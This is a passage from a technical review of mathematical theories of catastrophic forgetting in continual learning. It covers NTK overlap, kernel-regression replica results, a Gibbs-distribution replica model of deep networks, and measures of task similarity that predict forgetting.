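f_2(X_1) − f_1(X_1) = U_1 S_1 (V_1ᵀV_2) S_2 (S_2² + λI)^(−1) U_2ᵀ r.

The factor in the middle, V_1ᵀV_2, is the NTK overlap matrix. Its entries are the cosines of the angles between the directions that matter to task 1 and those that matter to task 2. If they are all zero, task 2 cannot affect task 1. With more than two tasks, the changes from later tasks add up, so a later task can also cancel damage caused by an earlier one.

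Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting grows as tasks align, but this holds only if the residual is held fixed. The overlap matrix depends on the inputs, not the labels. Two identical tasks overlap completely, but training on the second changes nothing because the residual is zero. Their measure of forgetting is the squared change in the outputs, so it counts improvements as well as damage. Even so, in a sequence of 15 rotated versions of MNIST, accuracy on the first task fell less when the largest eigenvalue of its overlap matrix with the last task was lower.

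The formula suggests keeping new updates orthogonal to the old gradients to reduce forgetting. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) stores gradients from earlier tasks and removes any component along them from each new update. Bennani and colleagues proved that in the lazy limit this prevents all forgetting on training examples whose gradients are in the memory. In Doan and colleagues' experiments, where the memory was limited, OGD reduced forgetting from 29.6 to 16.5 percentage points of accuracy on rotated MNIST, and from 22.7 to 8.3 on split CIFAR-100. They also found that the kernel stopped changing after the first task on split CIFAR-100 but kept drifting on the MNIST sequences, which made the stored gradients out of date.

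The change in the outputs depends only on the kernel and the residual, so one can compute it before training on the new task. Hidekel and Raviv (2026) did so in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, using the kernel measured at the end of task 1. The predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity above 0.99, which measures agreement in direction but not size, both for a fully connected network on split MNIST and for a small convolutional network on split CIFAR-10. One to six eigenvectors of the old task's kernel matrix accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the squared change.

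This concentration may explain why penalties on weight changes can fail. With a single output layer for all ten digits, accuracy fell by 99.6 percentage points per task under ordinary training and by 99.5 with the EWC penalty. Penalizing changes only along the vulnerable output directions reduced the drop to 11.3 points, but this requires keeping some inputs from the old tasks.

### What a training set of a given size teaches

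These formulas depend on the actual data of both tasks. Karakida and Akaho instead averaged the test error over random training sets, so their result depends only on the sizes of the training sets, the kernel and the similarity of the tasks. They assume that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution and differ only in the target function that gives the labels, whereas the permutation protocol changes the inputs and keeps the labels.

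The calculation breaks functions down into the kernel's eigenfunctions φ_i, or modes, which are similar to the harmonics of a vibrating string. Averaging K(x, x′)φ_i(x′) over the inputs x′ gives φ_i(x) multiplied by an eigenvalue η_i. The eigenvalues are usually large for slowly varying modes and small for finely detailed ones.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, had already used the replica method to solve the case of a single task. After P noise-free examples, the learned function contains on average a fraction 1 − q_i of mode i, where

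q_i = κ / (κ + Pη_i),

and κ is the positive number for which the fractions 1 − q_i add up to P. In other words, P examples pay for P modes' worth of learning, and the modes with the largest eigenvalues come first. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) treats this sum as a conservation law, which is exact for kernel regression on any finite training set and approximate for wide networks. A mode whose eigenvalue is exactly κ/P is half learned, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) uses this value as the approximate cutoff for what kernel regression can capture.

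If a target's coefficient on mode i is random with variance η_i², the average test error is

E = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ q_i² η_i², with γ = (1/P) Σ (1 − q_i)².

The sum is the error of the average learned function. The factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for the scatter around that average, since each random training set gives a somewhat different function.

The simplest case is a kernel with M equal eigenvalues and no others. For P = uM examples with u below 1, every q_i is 1 − u and γ is u. The error is then a fraction 1 − u of its initial value, so training with P equal to 40 per cent of M removes 40 per cent of the error.

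The formula also works for real images. Canatar and colleagues compared telling 0s from 1s with telling 8s from 9s in MNIST, using the NTK of a two-layer network. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but the second target had more of its weight in modes with small eigenvalues. The formula correctly predicted that the second task would need more examples. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) later proved the single-task replica formula in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*. Their proof gives explicit error bounds for finite training sets and holds under certain conditions on the kernel's eigenfunctions.

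### Two targets in sequence

In Karakida and Akaho's model, the coefficients of the two targets have correlation ρ in every mode. The targets are identical at ρ = 1 and unrelated at ρ = 0. The first task has P_1 training examples and the second has P_2.

With the result of task 1 held fixed, task 2 is an ordinary kernel regression on the second target minus f_1. The single-task formula then gives the error as a weighted sum of the squared difference in each mode. Karakida and Akaho then average these squares over the training sets of task 1. To do this, they add the weighted sum to the energy with a small multiplier J, compute the average of ln Z with replicas, and take the derivative at J = 0. They assume that all replicas are statistically alike and that the errors of the replicas on a random input are jointly Gaussian.

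Write q_i and γ for the quantities of task 1, and q′_i and γ′ for those of task 2. If the network trains on task 2 alone, it leaves an error e_i = q′_i² η_i² / (1 − γ′) in mode i. After training on both tasks in order, the error on the new task is

E_new = Σ [2(1 − ρ)(1 − q_i) + q_i²/(1 − γ)] e_i,

and the error on the old task is

E_old = Σ [2(1 − ρ) c_i η_i² + (q_i²/(1 − γ)) e_i],

where c_i = 1 − q′_i(2 − q_i) + q′_i²(1 − q_i)/(1 − γ′).

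The square bracket in E_new is the factor by which task 1 changes the error that task 2 alone would leave in each mode. If task 1 has fully learned a mode (q_i = 0), the factor is 2(1 − ρ), the mean squared difference between two random numbers of variance 1 and correlation ρ. For a network that starts from zero, the corresponding difference from the new target is 1. The old answer is therefore a better starting point than zero only if 2(1 − ρ) < 1, or ρ > ½.

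When task 1 has far more data than task 2, the network has learned nearly every mode that matters by the end of task 1, and the ratio of E_new to the error of training on task 2 alone tends to 2(1 − ρ). This ratio, G(2,2), measures anterograde interference. Its limit is 0.5 for ρ = 0.75 and 2 for unrelated targets (ρ = 0), where learning task 1 beforehand doubles the error on task 2. Karakida and Akaho also show that transfer is always negative if ρ is below √γ/(1 + √γ), whatever the sizes of the two training sets. For γ = 0.25, this bound is one third.

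The first term in E_old comes from the conflict between the targets, and the second is the error that remains uncorrected after both tasks. As P_2 grows, q′_i falls to 0 and c_i rises to 1, so the first term tends to 2(1 − ρ) Σ η_i². The network has then learned the second target exactly, and this limit is the squared distance between the two targets, which no amount of data reduces.

With M equal eigenvalues, P_1 = uM and P_2 = vM, the formulas reduce to

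G(2,2) = 1 + u(1 − 2ρ),

E_old / Σ η_i² = 2(1 − ρ)v + (1 − u)(1 − v).

In this special case, the threshold for positive transfer is ρ = ½ for any training set size. The network forgets, meaning that its error on task 1 is higher after task 2 than before it, whenever ρ is below (1 + u)/2. The better the network has learned task 1, the more similar the two targets must therefore be to avoid forgetting. For ρ = 0.9 and u = v = 0.5, the error on task 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.35. For u = v = 0.9, it rises from 0.1 to 0.19, and for u = v = 0.99, from 0.01 to about 0.2.

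Karakida and Akaho call this forgetting literally catastrophic because a slight difference between the targets is enough to cause it. But any single-head network would have the same problem after fully learning task 2, because the two tasks' labels conflict. Joint training with unlimited data would learn the average of the two targets, which would halve the total error but not eliminate it.

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, study lazy training without this conflict. The inputs of their tasks cluster around orthogonal centres, so a single function can fit every task. In their experiments, larger datasets for later tasks could greatly reduce the forgetting of earlier ones. Their upper bounds on forgetting become arbitrarily small if the number of examples, the width and the number of training steps grow together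 in the right proportions. The error that more data cannot remove therefore comes from the conflicting labels rather than from lazy training itself.

### Tests in wide networks

Karakida and Akaho tested the formulas on ReLU networks with three layers of weights and a width of 4,000. The networks learned artificial targets with 10-dimensional inputs and 100 examples per task, so the load was 0.025, close to the infinite-width limit. They ran 50 trials, training each network for 10,000 steps of gradient descent. The measured errors followed the theoretical lines. Both errors fell linearly as ρ increased, and the error on the old task fell more steeply.

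They varied the sizes of the training sets only in kernel regression, with 100 trials for each setting. Agreement with the theory was again excellent, but these runs test only the averaging over data, because they use the infinite-width kernel directly. The networks of width 4,000 better test whether the theory describes gradient descent in a finite network.

### Learning the same target twice

Even when the two targets are identical (ρ = 1), training again on new examples changes the learned function. Karakida and Akaho call the resulting gains self-knowledge transfer and the losses self-knowledge forgetting.

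When the training sets are equal in size and the labels are noise-free, training on the second set always lowers the error. The error is also lower than that from averaging two networks, each trained on one of the sets. With equal eigenvalues and u = v = 0.4, one training set leaves an error of 0.6, the average of two networks 0.48, and sequential training 0.36. Training on both sets together would leave 0.2, so sequential training doesn't use all the information in them.

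When the two training sets differ in size, training on both in turn can give a larger error than training on the larger set alone. If the first set is much larger, the error after both rounds tends to 1/(1 − γ′) times the error after the first round, an increase of 25 per cent for γ′ = 0.2. If the second set is much larger, the final error is 1/(1 − γ) times what the second set alone would have given, because training on the small first set provides a bad starting point.

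This harm disappears when all eigenvalues are equal, because the error is then (1 − u)(1 − v), which is always lower than the error after either set alone. With a realistic spectrum, a large training set leaves errors mainly in modes with small eigenvalues. A small set contains too little information to learn these modes, but fitting its few examples exactly adds random errors to them. The order of the two sets does not affect the final error when the labels are noise-free.

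With many rounds of equal size, the error falls at every round, but label noise leaves an error that further rounds cannot remove. Karakida and Akaho tested this in two networks outside the theory's assumptions, using a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST and the convolutional network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained both by stochastic gradient descent with a cross-entropy loss instead of the squared error. With 500 images per round, the test error fell from round to round, and corrupting some of the labels slowed the improvement. When a first round of 10,000 images was followed by much smaller ones, the error no longer fell steadily. These results support the predicted direction of the effects, but the formulas cannot be used to predict their size in such networks.

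Further training on a small batch of new examples can make a well-trained network worse, even if every new label is correct. In the kernel simulations, the error eventually fell again after enough small rounds, but when only a few rounds were to follow, it was better to stop after the first.

### Separate heads do not interact

The theory above is for a network with one output. Karakida and Akaho point out that in the infinite-width limit, a network with several heads behaves like several separate single-output networks, because the gradients of different heads are orthogonal.

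In a wide network, the gradients of two heads barely overlap because their initial readout weights are random. The heads share no readout weights, so any overlap must come from the hidden layers. For one hidden layer, this overlap is an average over neurons of terms proportional to a_i b_i, where a_i and b_i are the initial readout weights of the two heads. These products have random signs and largely cancel, so the average is only of order 1/√N, where N is the width, and it vanishes as the network widens. Within a single head, the corresponding terms are proportional to a_i², which is positive, so they do not cancel. At a width of 10,000, the overlap between heads is therefore about 1 per cent of the overlap within one head.

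With fixed features, training only the second head on task 2 leaves the first head's output unchanged. Forgetting F(2,1) is 0 and G(2,2) is 1 for any pair of tasks, so the tasks neither interfere with nor help each other. By contrast, the two-headed students of Lee and colleagues forgot a great deal, because a few hidden units served both heads and changed substantially.

The heads are independent only if training on the new task leaves the old heads untrained. A digit classifier with ten outputs usually violates this condition, because the label "2" also sets a target of 0 for the other nine outputs. Hidekel and Raviv add that a softmax, the usual last step that turns outputs into probabilities, couples the heads because the probabilities must add up to one. The near-total forgetting in their digit experiments is therefore compatible with Karakida and Akaho's remark.

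The infinite-width lazy limit cannot describe how training one head damages features that another head depends on, or how features learned for one task help a later one. Both effects require either features that move during training or enough examples for the small overlaps between heads to add up, as they can when P grows in proportion to N. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) calculates how forgetting changes as γ0 increases from zero and the features begin to move.

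## A deep network with one shared output: the replica calculation

The kernel theories above describe the outcome of a particular training procedure, gradient descent in a lazy network. Shan and colleagues instead specify how probable each setting of the weights is after a task, given the weights before it, and then average over all settings. Their network is single-head, so all tasks share one readout.

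### The cost of a new task

Let Θ_t stand for all the weights after task t, that is, the readout weights a_t and the hidden weights W_t. The cost of task t, given the weights Θ_(t−1) that the previous task left behind, is

E(Θ_t) = ½ Σ (f_t(x) − y)² + ‖Θ_t‖²/(2βσ²) + (λ/2β) ‖Θ_t − Θ_(t−1)‖².

The sum runs over the training examples of task t. The second term favours small weights, and σ sets their typical size. The third term is the perturbation penalty, which applies equally to every weight, unlike the one in EWC. Task 1 has no perturbation penalty because there are no earlier weights to stay close to.

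Both penalties contain a factor 1/β, which cancels when the Gibbs distribution multiplies the cost by β:

p(Θ_t | Θ_(t−1)) = exp[−(β/2) Σ (f_t(x) − y)² − ‖Θ_t‖²/(2σ²) − (λ/2) ‖Θ_t − Θ_(t−1)‖²] / Z(Θ_(t−1)).

As β goes to infinity, the probability of any misfit goes to zero, but the strength of the penalties does not change. The network therefore fits every task exactly when it learns it, so F(t,t) = 0, and the penalties determine only which of the many exact solutions are likely. In the kernel theories, by contrast, adding λI to the kernel matrix left the new task partly unlearned.

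The weights after task t depend on the past only through Θ_(t−1), so the sequence Θ_1, Θ_2, …, Θ_T is a Markov chain. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the joint distribution of Θ_1, …, Θ_T. Every other quantity in the theory is an average over this distribution.

The two-weight network from the first section shows what λ does. Its first task had the example x = (1, 1) with label 1, so the exact solutions satisfied w_1 + w_2 = 1 and were centred on (½, ½). Suppose task 2 has the example x = (1, 0) with label 0. This forces w_1 to be 0 and leaves w_2 free. The two penalties then pull w_2 towards 0 and towards its old value, and on average it keeps a fraction

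λ̃ = λ / (λ + 1/σ²)

of that value. The average output on the old example is therefore λ̃/2. At λ = 0 the network has no memory of task 1 and the average output is 0. As λ goes to infinity, the weights move straight to the nearest point on the new line of solutions, and the average output is ½. The weights (0, 1) would fit both tasks, but even the strongest penalty does not lead there, because the network chose its task 1 weights without knowing about task 2.

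### Keeping the future out of the past

The normaliser Z(Θ_(t−1)) is large if the old weights lie close to good solutions of task t and small if they lie far away, so one cannot drop it as a constant.

Without dividing by Z at each step, the joint distribution would favour task 1 weights that happen to suit task 2. In the two-weight example with λ → ∞, the weights after task 1 and after task 2 would both be (0, 1), the result of training on both tasks together, and the network would forget nothing. Dividing by Z makes the model sequential by keeping later tasks from influencing earlier weights, but it also makes the replica method necessary.

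### The calculation step by step

The starting point is the generating function

M(ℓ) = ⟨exp(iℓ f_T(x))⟩,

where x is any input, old or new, and the angle brackets denote the average over the whole chain. The derivatives of M at ℓ = 0 give the mean and variance of the output after T tasks, so a single integral contains both.

Shan and colleagues then apply the replica identity to each factor 1/Z(Θ_(t−1)), which adds n − 1 copies of Θ_t, all starting from the same Θ_(t−1). These copies form side branches off a main trajectory from Θ_1 to Θ_T. Each branch is one step long because the next task continues only from the main trajectory. Task 1 has no side branches because its normaliser is a constant.

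The squared errors are the next obstacle. A standard identity, the Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation, turns the exponential of a square into an integral over an exponential with a linear term:

exp(−βu²/2) ∝ ∫ exp(−v²/(2β) − ivu) dv.

Here u is the error f(x) − y on one example. This step adds a new variable v for every example in every copy of the network. In the limit β → ∞, the term v²/(2β) disappears and v forces the output to equal its label exactly.

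The output now appears only linearly in the exponent, and it is linear in the readout weights, which have a Gaussian prior. (The prior is the distribution that the two penalties would give without any data.) The integral over the readout weights can therefore be done exactly at any width. The exponent then contains the feature overlaps (1/N) Σ φ_i(x) φ_i(x′) for every pair of inputs, every pair of copies and every pair of times, each multiplied by the covariance of the corresponding readout weights.

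The hidden weights are harder, because the features depend on them nonlinearly. This is where the infinite-width limit comes in. The prior contributes a term for each of the N neurons, while the data act only through the P variables v of each copy. If N grows and P stays fixed, the data can barely shift the distribution of the hidden weights, which therefore follow their prior:

W_t = λ̃ W_(t−1) + fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ²(1 − λ̃).

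Each overlap is an average over N neurons, so it self-averages, and one can replace it with its mean under the prior. No other step requires the network to be wide. At a finite load α, this replacement fails, and the calculation becomes much harder.

The exponent is now quadratic in the variables v, but it still couples the copies. Since all the side copies at one step are statistically alike, they interact only through p_t, the sum of v over the copies. Shan and colleagues treat p_t as a separate variable, which decouples the copies. They then integrate out the n − 1 side copies one by one and let n go to 0. This leaves an ordinary Gaussian integral over p_t and the v of the main trajectory.

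Unlike many replica calculations, this one involves no guess about how the replicas resemble each other, because the Gaussian prior already fixes their covariances. The step from whole-number n to n = 0 is still not rigorous, so it is worth checking the result against cases solvable by other methods.

### The predictor

The average output after T tasks is

⟨f_T(x)⟩ = Σ_s K̃_Ts(x, X_s) c_s, for s = 1 to T,

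where X_s are the training inputs of task s and K̃_Ts is a kernel that depends on both times. The list c_s contains one coefficient for each example and comes from the average of −iv. The coefficients follow one after another from

c_t = K̃_tt(X_t, X_t)^(−1) [Y_t − Σ_(s<t) K̃_ts(X_t, X_s) c_s].

The sum inside the square brackets is the average output that the network would give on the inputs of task t if that task had no data. The bracket is therefore a residual, as in the chain of kernel regressions, and c_t corrects it. Each coefficient stays fixed once it is set. Later tasks add their own terms to the output, and the old terms fade or persist depending on how K̃_Ts changes with T. A sequence of T tasks requires T inversions of a P × P matrix, whatever the width of the network.

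In the two-weight example, the kernels are dot products of the inputs multiplied by a variance. The recursion then gives an average output of λ̃/2 on the old example, which matches the result of the direct calculation without replicas.

The theory also gives the variance of the output across draws of the weights. The expected forgetting is the error of the average output plus a contribution from this variance. The variance is proportional to σ^(2(L+1)), so Shan and colleagues take σ to be small and compute F from the average output alone. In a ReLU network with λ → ∞, taking σ to be small does not change the average output, because σ cancels out of the predictor.

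### Kernels that depend on two times

The NNGP kernel compares two inputs that pass through the same random network. During sequential learning, one input may pass through the network as it is after task t and the other through the network as it was after an earlier task s. The theory needs two such kernels:

- K_ts(x, x′) is the average overlap of the features when W_t and W_s lie on the same trajectory.
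- Q_ts(x, x′) is the average overlap when they belong to different replicas, which have only the weights up to task s − 1 in common.

The covariances of the readout weights in these two situations are

m_ts = σ² [λ̃^(t−s) + λ̃^(t+s−1)] / (1 + λ̃) and

q_ts = σ² [λ̃^(t−s+2) + λ̃^(t+s−1)] / (1 + λ̃),

except that q_t1 = 0, since different replicas have no weights in common before task 1. The kernel in the predictor combines all four quantities:

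K̃_ts(x, x′) = m_ts K_ts(x, x′) − q_ts Q_ts(x, x′).

Under the prior, m_ts K_ts is the covariance between the outputs f_t(x) and f_s(x′), and q_ts Q_ts is the part of it that comes from the weights Θ_(s−1). The difference, K̃_ts, is therefore the covariance that remains once Θ_(s−1) is known. When the network learns task s, its old weights are already set, so it can fit the new labels only through the weight changes that the penalty allows. Each step of the recursion is an ordinary Gaussian regression with this remaining covariance as its kernel.

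For ReLU neurons, the kernels have closed formulas that build up layer by layer. Starting from x·x′/D for the raw inputs, the kernel of layer l follows from that of layer l − 1 through

K_ts(x, x′) = (√(ab)/2π) [(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ], with cos θ = c/√(ab).

Here a and b are the variances of the weighted sums entering a neuron for inputs x and x′, and c is the covariance of the two sums. In terms of the previous layer's kernels, a = m_tt K_tt(x, x), b = m_ss K_ss(x′, x′) and c = m_ts K_ts(x, x′). The recursion for Q_ts is the same except that c = q_ts Q_ts(x, x′).

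The passage of time thus acts like an additional angle between inputs. Within one network, an image has an angle of 0 to itself, but if λ̃ = ½, its first-layer representations after task 1 and after task 2 are already about 55 degrees apart, because the hidden weights have partly changed at random.

These random changes add up across layers. In a network of linear neurons, the kernel for the first task is

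K̃_t1(x, x′) = σ^(2(L+1)) λ̃^((L+1)(t−1)) x·x′/D.

Each further task therefore multiplies the contribution of task 1 by λ̃^(L+1), with one power of λ̃ for each layer of weights. With λ̃ = 0.9, this factor is 0.81 for one hidden layer and 0.35 for nine. At finite λ, a deep network needs a stronger penalty than a shallow one to retain the same fraction of task 1's contribution.

### From no memory to the smallest change

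At λ = 0, all the weights are drawn afresh for each task, so K̃_ts vanishes whenever t ≠ s, and the predictor reduces to NNGP kernel regression on the last task alone.

This case does not describe gradient descent without a penalty, which corresponds to λ → ∞ in the Gibbs model. Gradient descent starts from the old weights, and in a lazy network it stops at the exact solution closest to them. Similarly, when λ → ∞, the network makes the smallest change to its weights that fits the new task.

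When λ is very large, the new weights differ from the old ones only by small random amounts δ, with a variance of about 1/λ for each weight before the data come in. The output for x then changes by g(x)·δ, where g(x) is its gradient with respect to the weights. The covariance between the changes for two inputs is

K̃_ts(x, x′) ≈ g(x)·g(x′)/λ = K_NTK(x, x′)/λ, for s ≥ 2.

The tangent kernel appears because the penalty keeps the weights in a region so small that the output is linear in them. Shan and colleagues prove the equality from the layer recursion. In this limit, λK̃ for L layers satisfies

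λK̃^(L) = K_GP^(L) + σ² K̇^(L) · λK̃^(L−1),

where K̇ is the average product of the slopes of the activation function for the two inputs. For ReLU neurons it equals (π − θ)/2π. The NTK obeys the same recursion from the same starting value, x·x′/D, so the two are identical. The first term on the right comes from the last layer of weights and the second from all the layers below.

The factors of 1/λ cancel in the predictor. The average output after task 1 is kernel regression with the NNGP kernel. From the second task on, each task corrects the previous average output with the NTK. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama derived the same update from gradient descent, although the Gibbs model contains no training dynamics. This agreement is a second check on the replica step, this time for networks of any depth.

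The first task differs because it has no earlier weights to stay close to. The Gibbs distribution samples from all the task's exact solutions and gives more probability to those with smaller weights, which results in regression with the NNGP kernel. Gradient descent, in contrast, starts the first task from the random initial weights. One could mimic this in the Gibbs model by placing an empty task before the first one, and the NTK would then apply from the start.

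The example with two orthogonal inputs shows how the result depends on λ. As before, the network has one hidden layer, x₁ has the label 1 in task 1, and x₂ has the label −1 in task 2. After task 1, the average output at x₂ is now 0.32 rather than 0.16, because the first task uses the NNGP kernel. After task 2, the recursion gives these values:

| λσ² | λ̃ | Average output at x₁ | F(2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
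| 0 | 0 | −0.32 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

With the NTK for both tasks, F(2,1) was 0.03, so the choice of kernel for the first task matters much less here than the strength of the penalty.

Shan and colleagues computed the effect of λ on permuted MNIST for a network with nine hidden layers and 2,000 images per task. When task 2 shuffled all the pixels, a stronger penalty greatly reduced the error on task 1, for both training and test images. When task 2 shuffled only 5 per cent of the pixels, the error stayed low at every λ. In that case a solution to task 2 also works for task 1, even if the network learns it from scratch, so the penalty makes little difference.

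At finite λ, the hidden features can change substantially from one task to the next, unlike in the lazy kernel theories. Shan and colleagues present this as an advantage of their approach. In the infinite-width limit, however, the hidden weights follow the prior, so nearly all of this change is random drift rather than the adaptation to the tasks that occurs in rich training. The model at finite λ therefore does not replace a theory of feature learning.

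### Freezing the hidden layers

Shan and colleagues use a simpler version of the theory for most of their results on shared readouts. They draw the hidden weights once at random, keep them fixed for all tasks, and train only the readout. In the limit λ → ∞, the NNGP kernel then replaces the NTK in every update.

They call this random-feature version "naive" and justify it by noting that learning changes the hidden weights of very wide networks only slightly. Its advantage is that each task's inputs become a set of fixed points in the N-dimensional feature space, and each learned rule becomes a single readout vector in that space. Their measures of task relation compare the points and readout vectors of two tasks.

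Small changes to the hidden weights can still have a large combined effect on the output, however, because there are so many weights. In a ReLU network with L hidden layers, K_NTK(x, x) is L + 1 times K_GP(x, x), so the hidden weights supply half of K_NTK(x, x) when there is one hidden layer and ten elevenths when there are ten. In the example with two orthogonal inputs, freezing the hidden layer lowers the output at x₁ to 0.58. It also raises F(2,1) from 0.04 to 0.18, because readout-only learning spreads the correction for x₂ to x₁ twice as strongly, which makes the squared error four times as large.

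Shan and colleagues tested the simplification numerically by comparing the simplified version with the full theory on artificial sequences of tasks, made from CIFAR-100 images with random labels. They used ten hidden layers and 2,000 images per task, varied how many images the tasks shared and how often the labels of shared images disagreed, and averaged each case over 40 random draws. Forgetting of the first task behaved similarly in both versions, after two tasks and over long sequences. The measures of task relation from the simplified version also predicted forgetting in the full theory. They describe the agreement as qualitative, so the simplified formulas are more reliable for ranking pairs of tasks than for predicting the exact amount of forgetting.

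They also compared the simplified theory with trained networks on a sequence of 15 fully scrambled MNIST tasks, using nine hidden layers. The predicted accuracy on the first task was similar to that of networks trained by gradient descent with a penalty on weight changes. Online EWC, which keeps a running record of which weights matter, also gave similar accuracy when its record covered all earlier tasks equally. Plain gradient descent forgot more than the theory predicted, as did online EWC when its record covered only the latest task. In a perfectly lazy network, plain gradient descent would also find the solution closest to the old weights, so its extra forgetting may mean that the features of these finite networks changed.

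## Three measures of task relation and the forgetting they predict

Two tasks can be similar in several ways at once. Shan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary animal that smells mixtures of odours and must respond left or right. In its first task, only one odour determines the correct response. A second task might use the same odours but make a different one decisive, or keep the decisive odour but reverse the responses. It might instead keep the decisive odour and the responses but change the other odours, or use entirely new odours. A single similarity score cannot distinguish these cases, yet one would expect the reversed task to cause by far the most forgetting.

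The three measures are how much the inputs of two tasks overlap, how much of that overlap the tasks rely on, and how well the learned rules agree there. All three come from the simplified single-head theory, in which the hidden weights are frozen and the readout changes as little as possible (λ → ∞).

### Rule vectors and feature subspaces

Let Φ_i be the table of features for task i, with one row for each of its P examples and one column for each of the N neurons. Each row is a point in an N-dimensional space, and together the rows span a P-dimensional subspace. The readout is a vector in the same space. Only the part of it that lies within the subspace of task i affects the outputs on that task's training examples, because the rest is at right angles to every row. The projection matrix

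Π_i = Φ_iᵀ (Φ_i Φ_iᵀ)^(−1) Φ_i

extracts this part. The rule vector of task i is the smallest readout that fits the task on its own, divided by the length of the list of labels:

V_i = √N Φ_iᵀ (Φ_i Φ_iᵀ)^(−1) Y_i / ‖Y_i‖.

It lies entirely within the subspace of task i and encodes the whole rule that the network has learned.

The first measure, γ_feature, compares only the subspaces:

γ_feature = Tr(Π_1 Π_2) / P.

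γ_feature is the average squared length of random unit vectors from the subspace of task 1 after they are projected onto the subspace of task 2. It is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when they are identical. The NTK overlap matrix of Doan and colleagues contains similar information, but for gradients with respect to all the weights. Neither γ_feature nor the matrix depends on the labels.

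### Deriving the forgetting formula

The labels enter through the other two measures, which come directly from the calculation of forgetting. Suppose that the label lists of both tasks have the same length, and measure readouts and outputs in units of that length. After task 1, the readout is V_1. The part of it that affects task 2 is Π_2V_1, and training on task 2 replaces this part with V_2. The new readout is therefore V_1 − Π_2V_1 + V_2, and the outputs on the examples of task 1 change by A − B, where

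A = Φ_1V_2/√N and B = Φ_1Π_2V_1/√N.

A contains the outputs that the rule of task 2 gives on the inputs of task 1. B contains the outputs that came from the discarded part of the old rule. Since the network fitted task 1 exactly before the switch, this change is the whole error:

F(2,1) = ‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2A·B.

Shan and colleagues define the relevant-feature similarity γ_RF and the rule similarity γ_rule as

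γ_RF = V_2ᵀ M V_2 and γ_rule = V_2ᵀ M V_1,

with M = (Π_2Φ_1ᵀΦ_1Π_2 + Π_1Φ_2ᵀΦ_2Π_1) / 2N.

Multiplying out V_2ᵀMV_2 gives half of ‖A‖² plus half of ‖B‖² with the two tasks exchanged. If the tasks are statistically symmetric, so that exchanging them does not alter these quantities, γ_RF is (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2 and γ_rule is A·B. The result is

F(2,1) = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule).

They call the difference γ_RF − γ_rule the conflict between the tasks. It is small when the rules rely on different features, because both terms are small, and when they rely on the same features in the same way, because the terms cancel. It is large when the tasks share relevant features but use them differently.

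The geometry is simplest when the features of each task's examples are at right angles to one another and scaled so that the rule vectors have length 1. Then

γ_RF = (‖Π_1V_2‖² + ‖Π_2Π_1V_2‖²) / 2 and γ_rule = (Π_1V_2)·(Π_2V_1).

In this case, γ_RF measures how much of a rule survives projection onto the other task's subspace and back, and it cannot exceed 1. γ_rule is the dot product of the two rules after each is projected onto the other task's subspace.

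For symmetric tasks, γ_rule always lies between −γ_RF and γ_RF, because |2A·B| cannot exceed ‖A‖² + ‖B‖². Negative values require rules that oppose each other, and the longer the sequence, the less strongly every pair can do so. Three vectors can all be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −½, but for T vectors with equal pairwise angles the cosine cannot be below −1/(T − 1). Shan and colleagues found only values between 0 and γ_RF. In that range, forgetting is at most 2γ_RF.

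The vectors and projection matrices have infinitely many entries when N is infinite, but the measures need only kernels. With K_ij for the P × P table of NNGP similarities between the examples of tasks i and j,

A = K_12 K_22^(−1) Y_2/‖Y_2‖,

B = K_12 K_22^(−1) K_21 K_11^(−1) Y_1/‖Y_1‖,

γ_feature = Tr(K_22^(−1) K_21 K_11^(−1) K_12) / P.

One can therefore compute all three measures from two labelled datasets without training a network.

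### One example per task

A toy calculation, which does not come from Shan and colleagues' paper, shows how the measures work. Let each task have a single example, and let the two feature vectors have length 1 and dot product c. The label is 1 in task 1 and s in task 2, where s is either 1 or −1. Then K_11 = K_22 = 1 and K_12 = c, so A = sc and B = c². This gives

γ_feature = c², γ_RF = c²(1 + c²)/2, γ_rule = sc³ and F(2,1) = c²(1 − sc)².

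The factor c² appears because training on the second example changes the output on the first by only c times the correction. The factor (1 − sc)² is the squared size of the correction, since the network already outputs c on the second example before training on it.

At c = 0.5, forgetting is 0.0625 for equal labels and 0.5625 for opposite ones. With opposite labels it keeps rising with c and reaches 4 at c = 1, where the network must give the opposite answer to the same input. With equal labels it peaks at c = 0.5 and falls to 0 at c = 1. Forgetting can therefore also peak at intermediate similarity without any re-use of hidden units. The ReLU example from the previous section, with two inputs at right angles and opposite labels, has c = 0.32 and s = −1, for which the formula gives the same forgetting of 0.18.

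If the labels have a correlation ρ instead of always agreeing or always disagreeing, average forgetting is c²(1 + c² − 2ρc). Li and Hiratani derived the same two-task formula for their linear model with latent factors. The linear student of Asanuma and colleagues also fits the pattern if we divide its final error by the error of a student that always outputs 0. γ_RF is then (2r − 1)/r, the fraction of a task's input dimensions that the other task also uses, and γ_rule is q times γ_RF. For r = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the conflict formula gives 2(0.75 − 0.225) = 1.05, which matches their final error of 0.336 divided by the other student's error of 0.32.

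The toy example also shows that, without symmetry between the tasks, forgetting can depend on their order. Suppose both labels are 1 and the cosine between the feature vectors is still 0.5, but one vector has length 1 and the other length 2. If the network learns the shorter one first, its output on the longer one is already 1, so it does not need to change and forgets nothing. In the reverse order, its output on the shorter one is only 0.25, and correcting this causes a forgetting of 0.5625. Shan and colleagues rescale all images to the same length, which removes this particular asymmetry from the inputs.

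Other asymmetries can remain, and a theory that assumes symmetric tasks cannot capture the effects of task order. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that these effects are often small in common task sequences. But in Li and Hiratani's chain of five tasks, the final error differed sevenfold between the best and worst orders, so the assumption is riskier for sequences with a clear structure.

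### Targets and distractors

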